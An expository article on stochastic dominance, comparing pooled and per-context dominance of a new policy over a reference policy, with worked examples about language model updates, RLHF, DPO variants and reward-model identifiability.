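# Stochastic dominance over a reference policy: pooled across contexts or required in each one

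## Policies, rewards and stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance is a relation between two probability distributions. In its basic form, one distribution dominates another when it gives at least as much probability to good outcomes, wherever one draws the line between good and bad. Economists use the relation to rank uncertain prospects, such as investment portfolios, when they do not know how much risk the chooser will accept. The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* traces the relation's earliest uses to 1932 and its development as a working tool to 1969–1970.

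The same relation applies when AI developers must routinely decide whether a new version of a model is at least as good as the one people already use. If they mean at least as good overall, they need pooled dominance, which compares the distributions of all users' scores under each version. If they mean at least as good for everyone, they need conditional dominance, which makes a separate comparison for each kind of user or request. A new model can pass the pooled comparison while beginners, for example, get worse answers than before.

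### Policies, contexts and rewards

A policy is a rule that assigns, to each input, a probability for every possible output. Given the prompt 17 × 23, a policy might assign probability 0.9 to 391 and 0.1 to 381. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defines a language model this way, as a map from prompts to distributions over responses, and uses "language model" and "policy" interchangeably. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and collecting rewards, the input is a state of the world. For example, a robot at a junction might turn left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3.

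The reference policy is the existing policy that the new one must match or beat. It could be last month's release of a chatbot. In research on language models, it is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate human-written answers.

A context is the prompt, state or user that the policy receives before it acts, or a group that any of these belongs to. The multiplication question is a context, and so is the broader group "questions from beginners". The context mix is the probability distribution over contexts, for example 90% group A and 10% group B. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses a fixed distribution over prompts as its context mix, as is usual in the theory.

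A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is, such as 1 for the answer 391 and 0 for the answer 381. For language models, the number usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements. In tasks with many steps, the total reward is the sum of the rewards from each step, usually with later ones counting for less.

The reward is random because the context is drawn from the mix and the policy then draws a response to it. If a policy earns reward 1 with probability 0.9 in group A and 0.5 in group B, then under the 90/10 mix it earns 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. The reward distribution lists the probability of each reward value, here 0.86 for a reward of 1 and 0.14 for a reward of 0. When the context is fixed, only the response is random, so a policy has one reward distribution for each context and another for the whole mix.

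The cumulative distribution function F(t) is the probability that the reward is at most t. Suppose a coding assistant earns 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a usable answer with flaws and 2 for a fully correct one, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Then F(0) = 0.2, F(1) = 0.7 and F(2) = 1. F is flat between these values, so F(0.5) is also 0.2. A policy with a lower curve is better because it is less likely to earn low rewards.

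### First-order dominance

The new policy dominates the reference in the first order if

F_new(t) ≤ F_ref(t) for every threshold t.

The new policy dominates the reference if, at every threshold, it is no more likely than the reference to score at or below that threshold. This inequality is weak, so the reference dominates itself, and a developer who changes nothing always passes. Some authors also require a strict inequality at one or more thresholds.

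The table sets three candidate replacements against the coding assistant above.

| Policy | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Mean | F(0) | F(1) | Dominates the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | – |
| Candidate X | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Yes, first order |
| Candidate Y | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | No |
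| Candidate Z | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Second order only |

X and Y have the same mean, 0.2 above the reference's. X dominates the reference because its F is lower at 0 and at 1. Y does not, because it gives a wrong answer 30% of the time, compared with 20% for the reference, and under the definition no number of fully correct answers can make up for that.

The mean loses this information because it offsets losses against gains. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2019) uses the relevant identity in its proofs. The difference between two means equals the signed area between their cumulative curves. For Y, that area is (0.2 − 0.3) + (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.2, where the loss at the bottom contributes −0.1 and the gain higher up contributes +0.3. First-order dominance requires that no part of the area be negative, so it implies a mean at least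 as high.

Economists describe an evaluator by a utility function u, which gives the value the evaluator puts on each reward. An evaluator who never prefers less reward to more has a non-decreasing u. The new policy first-order dominates the reference exactly when every such evaluator expects at least as much utility from the new policy as from the reference.

The MIT lecture notes *Stochastic Dominance* prove this in two steps. Suppose first that dominance fails, so that F_new is above F_ref at some threshold t*. Take an evaluator who gives value 1 to any reward above t* and value 0 to the rest. This evaluator's utility is non-decreasing, and its expected value is 1 − F(t*), which is lower for the new policy, so they prefer the reference. For Y, this is someone who needs an answer that works at all, which the reference supplies 80% of the time and Y 70%.

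For the other direction, suppose that dominance holds and that each policy's outcomes are sorted from worst to best. With 100 typical responses, the reference has 20 zeros, 50 ones and 30 twos, and X has 10 zeros, 50 ones and 40 twos. X has a 1 in place of a 0 at positions 11 to 20, a 2 in place of a 1 at positions 61 to 70, and the same reward as the reference everywhere else. Replacing each reference outcome with X's outcome at the same rank therefore never lowers utility for someone who prefers more reward, whatever the exact shape of u.

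The pairing is by rank, regardless of prompt. The reference's 15th-worst response and X's 15th-worst response may answer different prompts, so a particular user can get a worse response from X than from the reference even though X dominates.

The utility reading matters in practice for learned rewards, which have no natural unit. First-order dominance survives if a developer replaces the scale 0, 1, 2 with 0, 1, 4, or relabels the rewards in any other way that keeps their order. The ranking by mean can change. Z had the higher mean on the old scale, but on the new one the reference averages 1.7 and Z averages 1.55.

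### Second-order dominance

Candidate Z almost never fails outright, but gives fewer fully correct answers than the reference. Its F is lower at 0 and higher at 1, so it does not first-order dominate the reference. A cautious evaluator might still prefer it, and second-order dominance captures that preference.

Write H(t) for the area under F up to the threshold t. The new policy dominates the reference in the second order if

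H_new(t) ≤ H_ref(t) for every threshold t.

Dai, Xue and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* that comparing the areas H(t) is the same as comparing E[max(0, t − R)], the expected shortfall of the reward R below a target t. A response that reaches the target counts as 0, and any other counts by the distance it falls short. For Z the area up to 1 is 0.05, against 0.20 for the reference. Up to 2 it is 0.05 + 0.80 = 0.85, against 0.20 + 0.70 = 0.90. Both areas grow linearly between these points, so checking the ends is enough, and beyond 2 the difference stays constant. Z therefore dominates the reference in the second order. Y does not, because its area up to 1 is 0.30, more than the reference's 0.20.

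The corresponding evaluators are risk-averse and prefer more reward. Their utility function is non-decreasing and concave, so each extra unit of reward adds no more value than the last. Second-order dominance holds exactly when all of them accept the new distribution in place of the old. An evaluator who values the three outcomes at 0, 1 and 1.5 expects 1.05 from Z and 0.95 from the reference, and so accepts Z. One who values them at 0, 1 and 4 has a convex utility, values perfect answers highly, and keeps the reference.

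Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Expectations* that second-order dominance amounts to a continuum of comparisons of conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst share of outcomes. This may be the easiest form of the condition for a developer to picture. The new policy's average over its worst 1% of outcomes must be at least as high as the reference's average over its own worst 1%, and the same must hold at 20%, 80% and every other share up to 100%, where the average is the ordinary mean. Over the worst 20% of responses, the reference averages 0 and Z averages 0.75.

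First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, since a curve that is nowhere higher has no more area under it. Second-order dominance implies a mean at least as high, as Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2001) note in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models*. Neither converse holds. Z dominates in the second order but not the first, and Y has the higher mean without dominating in either. Some textbooks, including the MIT notes, state the area condition only for distributions with equal means, which can confuse readers. That version isolates differences in risk, but a developer comparing two models wants the general one, since a new model will rarely have exactly the old model's average.

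### Costs, and policies that cannot be ranked

The inequality flips when lower values are better. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025) compares the run times of solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical problems. Solver A dominates solver B when F_A(t) ≥ F_B(t) for all t, meaning A is at least as likely to have finished by any given time. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply the same inequality to harm. Their training method, RAD, requires the learned policy's cost distribution to be stochastically smaller than the reference policy's. Multiplying every cost by −1 turns it into a reward and restores the original definition.

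First-order dominance does not rank every pair of policies. *Betting on Bets* (2026) describes it as a partial order, in which two distributions are incomparable whenever their cumulative curves cross. For example, an evaluator who needs a usable answer prefers the reference to Y, while one who cares only about perfect answers prefers Y, which gives them 60% of the time compared with the reference's 30%. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that the new policy is worse. It shows that some evaluator with non-decreasing utility would rather keep the old one, but others may disagree.

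Crossings are common in practice. In the solver comparison, the overall winner first-order dominated only two of its rivals, the ones ranked 8th and 16th. We can rank more pairs if we consider a narrower class of evaluators. For example, everyone who prefers shorter run times but treats all times up to 10 seconds as equally good prefers the winner to the 21st-ranked solver.

Stochastic dominance is a partial order, so there may be no policy that dominates all the others. Cen and colleagues treat this as their main difficulty. A developer with a reference policy has a simpler problem, a single comparison with a yes-or-no answer. But Cen and colleagues object that two solutions can both satisfy a constraint against a fixed reference and have the same expected utility even when one dominates the other, so the constraint alone does not identify the better one.

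### Why ask for more than a higher mean

One reason to require dominance rather than limit expected cost is that an average can hide an increase in rare, severe harms. Imagine a chatbot that leaks private data in 1 response out of 10,000, at a cost of 100, and is rude in 5% of responses, at a cost of 1. Its average cost is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. A new version that leaks three times as often but is rude only 2% of the time has an average cost of 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. A limit on expected cost would favour the new version, but it fails the dominance requirement because a cost of 100 has become more likely. Chittepu and colleagues argue against expected-cost constraints on these grounds, citing toxic text and leaks of private data as rare and severe harms.

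The developer also does not know whose utility function to use. Users of one model differ in how they weigh a wrong answer against a mediocre one, and the developer cannot ask them all. A dominance requirement avoids the choice. If a policy first-order dominates the reference policy, everyone who prefers more reward considers it at least as good. Second-order dominance guarantees this only for those who are also risk-averse.

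A developer who scores policies by their mean minus a penalty for variance can rank them differently from a risk-averse person. Princeton's lecture notes give an example with two lotteries. One pays 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal probability, and the other pays 0.1, 3 or 5.9 with equal probability. Both have mean 3, and the second has the higher variance, 5.607 against 5. Yet a risk-averse person whose utility rises by 2 per unit up to 3 and by 1 per unit after that prefers the second, with an expected utility of 5.033 against 5. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that if the developer instead subtracts the semideviation, which counts only deviations below the mean, with a weight of at most one, then a policy that dominates in the second order never receives the lower score. However, a higher score does not prove dominance.

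*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) ranks language models by first- and second-order stochastic dominance tests on two risks, drifting from instructions and producing toxic text, and compares the results with the mean win rate that public leaderboards use. Several of its tests allow limited violations of dominance, because requiring exact dominance leaves many pairs of models unranked. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares an expert's returns with those of a learned policy. It describes first-order dominance as a strong requirement that is hard to enforce directly during learning, and it penalises violations instead.

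## Pooled dominance and dominance in each context

The previous section compared coding assistants using one reward distribution for each. When users or requests vary, pooled and conditional dominance can give different results.

### The two requirements

Let w_c be the share of context c in the context mix, and let F_new(t | c) be the probability that the new policy scores at most t in context c. The gap in that context is

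D_c(t) = F_new(t | c) − F_ref(t | c).

If a score of 0 is a wrong answer, D_c(0) = −0.1 means that in context c the new policy gives 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 responses than the reference.

Conditional dominance requires D_c(t) ≤ 0 for every threshold t and every context c. When the contexts are a finite list of groups, this is groupwise dominance.

Pooled dominance requires only that the new policy's pooled curve never lie above the reference's. A policy's pooled curve is F(t) = Σ_c w_c F(t | c), the average of its per-context curves weighted by the context mix.

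Economists have tested conditional dominance on data about people. Delgado and Escanciano (2013), in *Conditional Stochastic Dominance Testing*, define it for a continuous context such as age. They require the inequality to hold almost surely, so contexts that never occur do not count, and they let the analyst restrict it to a chosen range of outcomes and contexts. Both features are useful for AI. For example, a developer could require dominance only at the low scores that stand for harmful answers.

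### Why dominance in every context implies pooled dominance

Suppose both policies face the same context mix. Then

F_new(t) − F_ref(t) = Σ_c w_c F_new(t | c) − Σ_c w_c F_ref(t | c) = Σ_c w_c D_c(t).

If no D_c(t) is positive, the sum on the right cannot be positive either, so the new policy dominates in the pool.

The first step uses the same w_c for both policies. If the weights differ between policies, for example because a robot's actions lead it into different states, the conclusion can fail, as a later section on Simpson reversals shows.

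With a continuum of prompts, the sum becomes an integral. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses this form of the argument to analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards responses that a reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Gans assumes that the reward model measures true quality without error. The best policy under the penalty then multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's quality, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

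Suppose the factor doubles with each extra point, and the starting model gives rewards 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying these by 1, 2 and 4 gives 0.2, 1.0 and 1.2, which rescale to about 0.08, 0.42 and 0.50. Probability has moved towards higher rewards, so the trained policy dominates the starting one on this prompt. If all responses to a prompt are equally good, the probabilities don't change and the weak inequality still holds. Gans therefore gets dominance on every prompt and, by averaging over the same prompts, dominance in the pool. This result depends heavily on the assumption about the reward model. If the reward model scores bad answers to some prompts too highly, training makes those answers more likely.

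The proof also works for second-order dominance. The area under a weighted average of curves is the weighted average of their areas, so the difference H_new(t) − H_ref(t) in the pool is again a weighted average of the differences in each context. If H_new(t) ≤ H_ref(t) in every context, the same inequality holds in the pool.

### Why the converse fails

For example, user group A might make 90% of requests and group B the other 10%. The reference policy treats the two groups alike, but the new policy does not.

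| Policy | Share of mix | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Mean | Gap at 0 | Gap at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, in either group | – | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.10 | – | – |
| New, group A | 90% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.40 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| New, group B | 10% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| New, pooled | 100% | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 1.32 | −0.06 | −0.16 |

The new policy first-order dominates the reference when the groups are pooled. In group B, however, the reference dominates the new policy, because the new policy gives a wrong answer half the time and the reference only a fifth of the time. The new policy also fails second-order dominance in group B, since the area under its cumulative distribution function up to 1 is 0.5, against 0.2 for the reference.

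The pooled gap at 0 is 0.9 × (−0.10) + 0.1 × 0.30 = −0.06. Group B's loss is three times group A's gain, but A has nine times the weight. A large enough share for B would reverse the pooled result, and the section on changes in the context mix gives the threshold.

Delgado and Escanciano found a real case in data from the National Supported Work Demonstration, a randomised trial of job training in the United States in the 1970s. They tested whether the average effect on later earnings was non-negative at every age, with age as the context. They found evidence against this, mainly because the training did not benefit participants aged 17 to 21. Methods that pool all ages could not reveal this. Their test concerned average earnings, but a lower average at some age also rules out dominance at that age.

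In a second example, the two groups are equally large. Policy P gives group A the good distribution (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) and group B the bad one (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and policy Q does the reverse. Both policies have the pooled distribution (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), so each weakly pooled-dominates the other, but neither conditionally dominates the other. A developer could replace P with Q without changing the pooled scores, even though group A's rate of wrong answers would rise from 10% to 50%.

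### Which evaluators agree

The previous section described dominance between two distributions as agreement among all evaluators who never prefer less reward to more. Pooled dominance is likewise agreement among all evaluators whose utility u(r) is non-decreasing and depends only on the reward. Conditional dominance is agreement among all evaluators whose utility u(c, r) is non-decreasing in r and may depend on the context c in any way.

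Lambert and Ramos, in *Welfare Comparisons*, work with the second kind of utility. They compare distributions of household income when households of different types, such as couples and single people, have different needs, and they give each type its own utility function. Their starting formula carries over directly. Let u′(c, t) be the marginal utility, the value an evaluator puts on a small increase in reward at level t in context c. Integration by parts gives

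expected utility of new − expected utility of reference = −Σ_c w_c ∫ u′(c, t) D_c(t) dt.

With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the integral is a sum of two terms for each context: the gap at 0 times the value of moving from 0 to 1, and the gap at 1 times the value of moving from 1 to 2.

If utility does not depend on the context, u′ factors out of the sum over contexts, leaving the pooled gap Σ_c w_c D_c(t). The previous section's result for two distributions, which Belzunce (2010) also states in *An Introduction to the Theory of Stochastic Orders*, then applies to the pooled curves.

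Now let utility depend on the context. If every D_c(t) is at most 0, every term in the formula favours the new policy or is neutral, whatever the marginal utilities are. Suppose instead that D_c(t) is positive in some context c* at some threshold t*. An evaluator who assigns value 1 to a reward above t* in context c*, and 0 to everything else, has a utility that is non-decreasing in the reward, but their expected utility is w_c* × D_c*(t*) lower under the new policy than under the reference. So if dominance fails in even one context that occurs, some evaluator prefers the reference.

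In the running example, this evaluator cares only whether users in group B get a usable answer. The reference scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 on that measure, and the new policy scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The same characterisation holds for second-order dominance if the utilities are also required to be concave in the reward.

Gans concludes that RLHF with an accurate reward model raises or leaves unchanged the expected value of any non-decreasing function of quality. His proof supports the stronger conclusion that the function can differ from one prompt to the next, because the trained policy dominates the reference policy on every prompt.

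An evaluator can reject the new policy without ignoring the 90% of users in group A, which weakens the objection to conditional dominance that hardly anyone would ignore so many users. Suppose an evaluator wants usable answers and considers a score of 1 as good as a score of 2. The new policy reduces wrong answers in group A by 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 of all answers and increases them in group B by 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03. The evaluator prefers the reference if they consider a wrong answer in group B more than three times as bad as one in group A. That could be reasonable if the people in B are asking about drug doses and the people in A about film plots. An evaluator who never values an improvement in B at more than three times the same improvement in A accepts the new policy.

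The choice between the two requirements depends on whether the developer is willing to assume that a point of reward is worth the same in every context. Pooled dominance allows any attitude to risk, but it relies on this assumption to compare users. Conditional dominance does not need the assumption, so it rules out some policies that most people would accept.

### Requirements between the two

A developer may know something about how contexts compare without knowing exact weights. For instance, they may think a better answer matters more to beginners than to experts. Atkinson and Bourguignon (1987), in *Income Distribution and Differences in Needs*, developed a method for this kind of judgement, and Lambert and Ramos extend it. The analyst ranks household types from neediest to least needy and checks dominance for the neediest type alone, then for the two neediest merged, and so on until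 the last check covers everyone. All the checks succeed exactly when the change is acceptable to every evaluator who prefers more income to less and, at any given income, values an extra unit more for a needier household.

To relate this to the other requirements, we number the groups 1 to n, starting with the neediest. Let K_j(t) = w_1 D_1(t) + … + w_j D_j(t) be the sum of the weighted gaps over the first j groups, with K_0(t) = 0.

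| Requirement | Condition, at every threshold t |
|---|---|
| Pooled dominance | The final total K_n(t) is at most 0 |
| Sequential dominance | Every total K_j(t) is at most 0 |
| Groupwise dominance | The total never rises from one group to the next |

Delgado and Escanciano build their test on the condition in the last row. For a continuous context such as age, they add up the gap from the youngest participant onwards. Conditional dominance holds exactly when this running total never increases. Pooled dominance depends only on the final total.

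Suppose group A is the needier group in the running example. At threshold 0, the total is −0.09 after A and −0.06 after B. At threshold 1, it is −0.18 after A and −0.16 after B. The total stays below 0 at both thresholds, so the new policy passes the sequential checks, but it rises when B is added, so groupwise dominance fails. If B is the needier group instead, the total at threshold 0 is +0.03 after B, and the new policy fails the first check. The sequential method therefore protects a small group only if the developer ranks it near the top.

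Finding a useful compromise by adding restrictions may also be hard. In *Bounded Sequential Dominance Criteria*, Ooghe (2004) tried to exclude extreme evaluators from Atkinson and Bourguignon's method by putting both lower and upper bounds on the priority of needier households. The only utility functions that satisfied all his conditions were straight lines with one common slope, so the criterion reduced to a comparison of average income, which dominance was supposed to improve on. Ooghe had to keep either the lower or the upper bounds, which gave two separate criteria.

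### Groups and single prompts

Conditional dominance becomes stricter as the contexts become finer. Dominance on every prompt implies dominance in every group, provided that both policies face the same prompts within the group, and dominance in every group implies pooled dominance. Both implications follow by averaging, first over the prompts in a group and then over the groups. Splitting a context may reveal a violation of dominance.

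For example, the new policy dominates in group A above. Suppose half of A's requests are about algebra and half about geometry, and the reference gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) on both. The new policy could give (0, 0.2, 0.8) on algebra and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) on geometry, which average to (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). Its chance of scoring at most 1 on geometry is then 0.8, compared with the reference's 0.7, so a groupwise check would miss that it doesn't dominate on geometry.

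If dominance is required on every prompt, then wherever the reference always earns the top reward of 2, the new policy must always earn 2 as well. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, dominance on a prompt means a success rate at least as high as the reference's, so the success rate cannot drop on any prompt. This is a lot to ask of a model update that changes behaviour across millions of prompts.

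Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, deliberately replace a constraint on each training example with a coarser, pooled one. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on triples of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. They interpret DPO as a relaxation of the constraint that, on every triple, the new policy must favour the preferred answer at least as strongly as the reference does, measured by the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Their own method pools these log ratios across all triples into one distribution per policy, and penalises violations of first-order dominance between the two distributions. A policy can therefore favour the better answer less strongly than the reference does on some prompts and still satisfy the constraint, if it improves enough on others.

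They define dominance by quantiles, requiring the new policy's value to be at least as high as the reference's at every percentile. For two distributions, this is equivalent to comparing cumulative curves. The proof above uses the curves because probabilities average across contexts and quantiles do not. In the running example, the new policy's 30th percentile is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, with a weighted average of 0.9, but the pooled 30th percentile is 1.

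### Dominance and improvement in every episode

Even if the new policy dominates the reference on every prompt, it can still do worse in some episodes. An episode is one run of a policy, from the context it receives to the reward it earns. If we independently draw one response from each policy in group A, where the new policy dominates, the new response is worse with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.20. If we draw both responses from the reference, the second is worse than the first 31% of the time. A developer who required improvement in every episode, with independent draws, would therefore reject the reference policy as its own replacement.

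Whether one policy improves on another in every episode depends on how we pair their outcomes, and the two reward distributions do not determine the pairing. If we pair outcomes by rank, as in the previous section, a dominating policy never earns a lower reward than the policy it dominates. *Stochastic Orders* (Shaked and Shanthikumar, 2007), the standard reference, presents this as a construction of both random variables on the same probability space. Melnyk and colleagues use the same sorting in their training loss, where the i-th smallest log ratio of one policy is paired with the i-th smallest of the other, even if the two come from unrelated prompts.

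Econometricians keep the two ideas apart for this reason. *The Informativeness of Combined Experimental and Observational Data under Dynamic Selection* (2024) lists stochastic dominance in each cell of personal characteristics and group as one possible assumption, and monotone treatment response, under which treatment never makes any individual's outcome worse, as another. Nobody observes the same person both with and without the treatment, so data on outcomes can contradict monotone treatment response but cannot confirm it. A developer can sometimes run both policies on the same prompt, but with random sampling, a single pair of responses gives little information about either distribution.

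The two requirements also differ in how responses can be paired. Under conditional dominance, we can match each new response with a reference response from the same context so that the new one is never worse. Under pooled dominance, the match may come from a different context. Out of 100 typical responses in the running example, the new policy gives 14 wrong answers, nine in group A and five in group B. The reference gives 20, 18 in A and two in B. Sorting by rank pairs all 14 of the new policy's wrong answers with wrong answers from the reference, so the new response is never worse than its match. But the reference gives only two wrong answers in B, so at least three of the new policy's five wrong answers there must be paired with the reference's wrong answers in A.

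## How reward levels that differ between contexts affect pooled dominance

In the running example, the new policy dominated the reference in one of the two groups. Pooled dominance can also hold when the new policy dominates in no context. This can happen when rewards under both policies are much higher in some contexts than in others, for instance because a reward model gives high scores to almost any answer to an easy question.

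### How noise turns a higher mean into dominance

The effect follows from a theorem about gambles. Pomatto and colleagues consider a person who chooses between gambles X and Y while also facing an unrelated risk Z, such as a change in house prices. They prove that X has a higher mean than Y if and only if some Z, independent of X and Y, makes X + Z strictly first-order dominate Y + Z.

In their example, X pays +$12 or −$10 with equal probability and Y pays nothing. X has a mean of +$1 but does not dominate Y, because it loses money half the time. They construct a noise term Z with a standard deviation of $3,525 for which X + Z dominates Z. About 99% of Z is Gaussian, and the rest has heavier tails. They consider a risk of this size plausible for someone who may lose their job or whose house may change in value.

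After the noise Z is added, the gap between the two cumulative curves at a threshold s is a weighted average of the original gaps, with the gap at t weighted by the density of Z at s − t. If that density hardly changes over the $22 range where X and Y differ, all the original gaps get nearly the same weight. The result then has the sign of the area between the two original curves, which is the difference in means. The difficult part of the proof is the extreme thresholds, where the density of Z may fall quickly.

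A single Z can also rank any finite list of gambles by their means, if the means differ and all their moments are finite. For two gambles with equal means, some Z makes the one with the lower variance dominate in the second order. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (Guan, Zou and Hu, 2026) extends these results to the weaker relations beyond second-order dominance.

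### Baseline rewards as the noise

Let Z be the baseline reward of a context. Suppose the reference policy always earns Z, and the new policy earns Z + 12 or Z − 10 with equal probability in every context. Within one context Z is fixed, so it shifts both reward distributions by the same amount. The new policy earns less than Z half the time and the reference never does, so first-order dominance fails in every context. Second-order dominance fails too, because the new policy's expected shortfall below Z is 5 and the reference's is 0.

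In the pool, the comparison at a threshold t depends on how many contexts have baselines near t. If a baseline lies up to 12 points below t, the new policy lifts the reward above t half the time. If it lies up to 10 points above t, the new policy drops the reward to t or below half the time. Pooled dominance therefore holds exactly when the 12-point band below every threshold contains at least as many contexts as the 10-point band above it. If G is the cumulative distribution function of the baselines, the condition is

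G(t) − G(t − 12) ≥ G(t + 10) − G(t) for every threshold t.

Suppose the baselines follow a Laplace (two-sided exponential) distribution. Its density peaks at 0 and falls by the same proportion with each further point in either direction. The scale b is the average distance from 0. G(t) is ½e^(t/b) for t up to 0, and 1 − ½e^(−t/b) above 0.

For thresholds at or below −10, all three values of G come from the first formula, and the condition simplifies to

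e^(−12/b) + e^(10/b) ≤ 2.

At b = 100 the left side is 0.887 + 1.105 = 1.992, so the condition holds. At b = 50 it is 0.787 + 1.221 = 2.008, so the condition fails. The condition switches from failing to holding at a value of b just over 60.

The same inequality is enough for thresholds between −10 and 0. There G(t + 10) comes from the second formula, which never gives a higher value than the first would at the same point, so the condition is easier to meet. Between 0 and 12 the condition becomes

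e^((t−12)/b) − e^(−(t+10)/b) + 2e^(−t/b) ≤ 2.

The left side is convex in t, so it is largest at one end of the range. At b = 100 it equals 1.982 at t = 0 and 1.971 at t = 12, both below 2. For t above 12, the condition is e^(12/b) + e^(−10/b) ≥ 2, which holds for every b because the average of +12 and −10 is positive. So at b = 100 the new policy dominates in the pool, although it dominates in no context.

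For each threshold, the table gives the number of rewards per 10,000 at or below it under the new policy, minus the number under the reference policy. A positive number counts against the new policy.

| Spread of baselines | t = −100 | t = −10 | t = 0 | t = 12 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 100 | −7 | −18 | −45 | −72 | −30 |
| b = 50 | +3 | +16 | −80 | −177 | −30 |

The margins are small, and a developer would need a lot of data to tell the two rows apart at the low thresholds.

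With b = 100 the baselines have a standard deviation of about 141, far less than the $3,525 above. Pomatto and colleagues' figure isn't the smallest that would work, because they built their noise by a general method that covers any pair of gambles with different means. The shape of the distribution matters as well as its width. Gaussian baselines never produce dominance here, however wide they are, because the Gaussian density falls by a growing proportion with each further point from the mean. Far enough below the mean, the band above the threshold always contains more contexts than the band below, which violates dominance. With a standard deviation of 141, this happens from about 2.4 standard deviations below the mean, among the worst 1% of rewards. With 3,500 it happens only beyond about 58 standard deviations, where nobody would ever observe it.

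The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, found the same effect independently and uses a bound on this proportional rate of decline as his main condition. He also proves that options whose advantage depends on very small probabilities of extreme payoffs need much more background spread before they dominate. In the Laplace example, suppose the new policy earns 2 points above the baseline in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 1,000 points below it in the other. Its mean advantage is 0.998, almost the same as the +12/−10 policy's, but it needs a b of about 800 instead of 60 to dominate. Pooled dominance can therefore still exclude policies with rare severe harms when baselines vary moderately, but this protection weakens as the spread grows and the requirement approaches a comparison of means.

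The example also assumes that gains and losses are equally likely at every baseline. If the new policy instead always gains 12 in contexts with a baseline of 0 or more and always loses 10 in the rest, the mean advantage is still 1. But at b = 100 the new policy scores −100 or less 20.3% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the reference, so pooled dominance fails. A language model update could easily have this effect, for example by improving answers to easy questions and damaging answers to hard ones.

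### Bounded scores

Many scores are bounded, such as ratings from 0 to 10. If the baselines are bounded and the new policy adds the same +12/−10 gamble in every context, pooled dominance is impossible. The gamble drops some contexts below the lowest baseline, and no contexts start below it that the gamble could lift to offset this. With baselines spread evenly from −1,000 to 1,000, the new policy scores below −1,000 in 0.25% of cases and the reference never does. Pomatto and colleagues make the corresponding point about the top of the scale, that if Z is bounded, X + Z can dominate Y + Z only if the highest value of X is at least as high as the highest value of Y.

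Pooling can still create dominance on a bounded scale if the contexts differ in more than their reward level. Suppose two groups are equally large and scores are 0, 1 or 2.

| | Reference (0, 1, 2) | New policy (0, 1, 2) | Gap at 0 | Gap at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Group 2 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Pooled | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.05, 0.50, 0.45 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

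The new policy fails the dominance condition at threshold 0 in group 1 and at threshold 1 in group 2, so it dominates in neither group, but it clearly dominates in the pool. In group 1 it gives slightly more wrong answers and many more perfect ones, while in group 2 it gives slightly fewer perfect answers and many fewer wrong ones. At each threshold, one group's gain outweighs the other group's loss.

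### Preference data do not fix the level of each prompt

The baselines in these examples were real quantities. For a learned reward they may be arbitrary. Most reward models learn from comparisons in which an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption about such choices. The probability that an annotator prefers answer y to answer y′ on prompt x is

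σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

An answer with a reward one point higher therefore wins 73% of the time. Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x doesn't change the difference in reward between any two of those answers, so the predicted probability stays the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove in *Poolwise* that the training loss also stays the same, whatever constant each prompt receives. Even unlimited comparisons cannot determine c(x). The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same result and concludes that a reward model is a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

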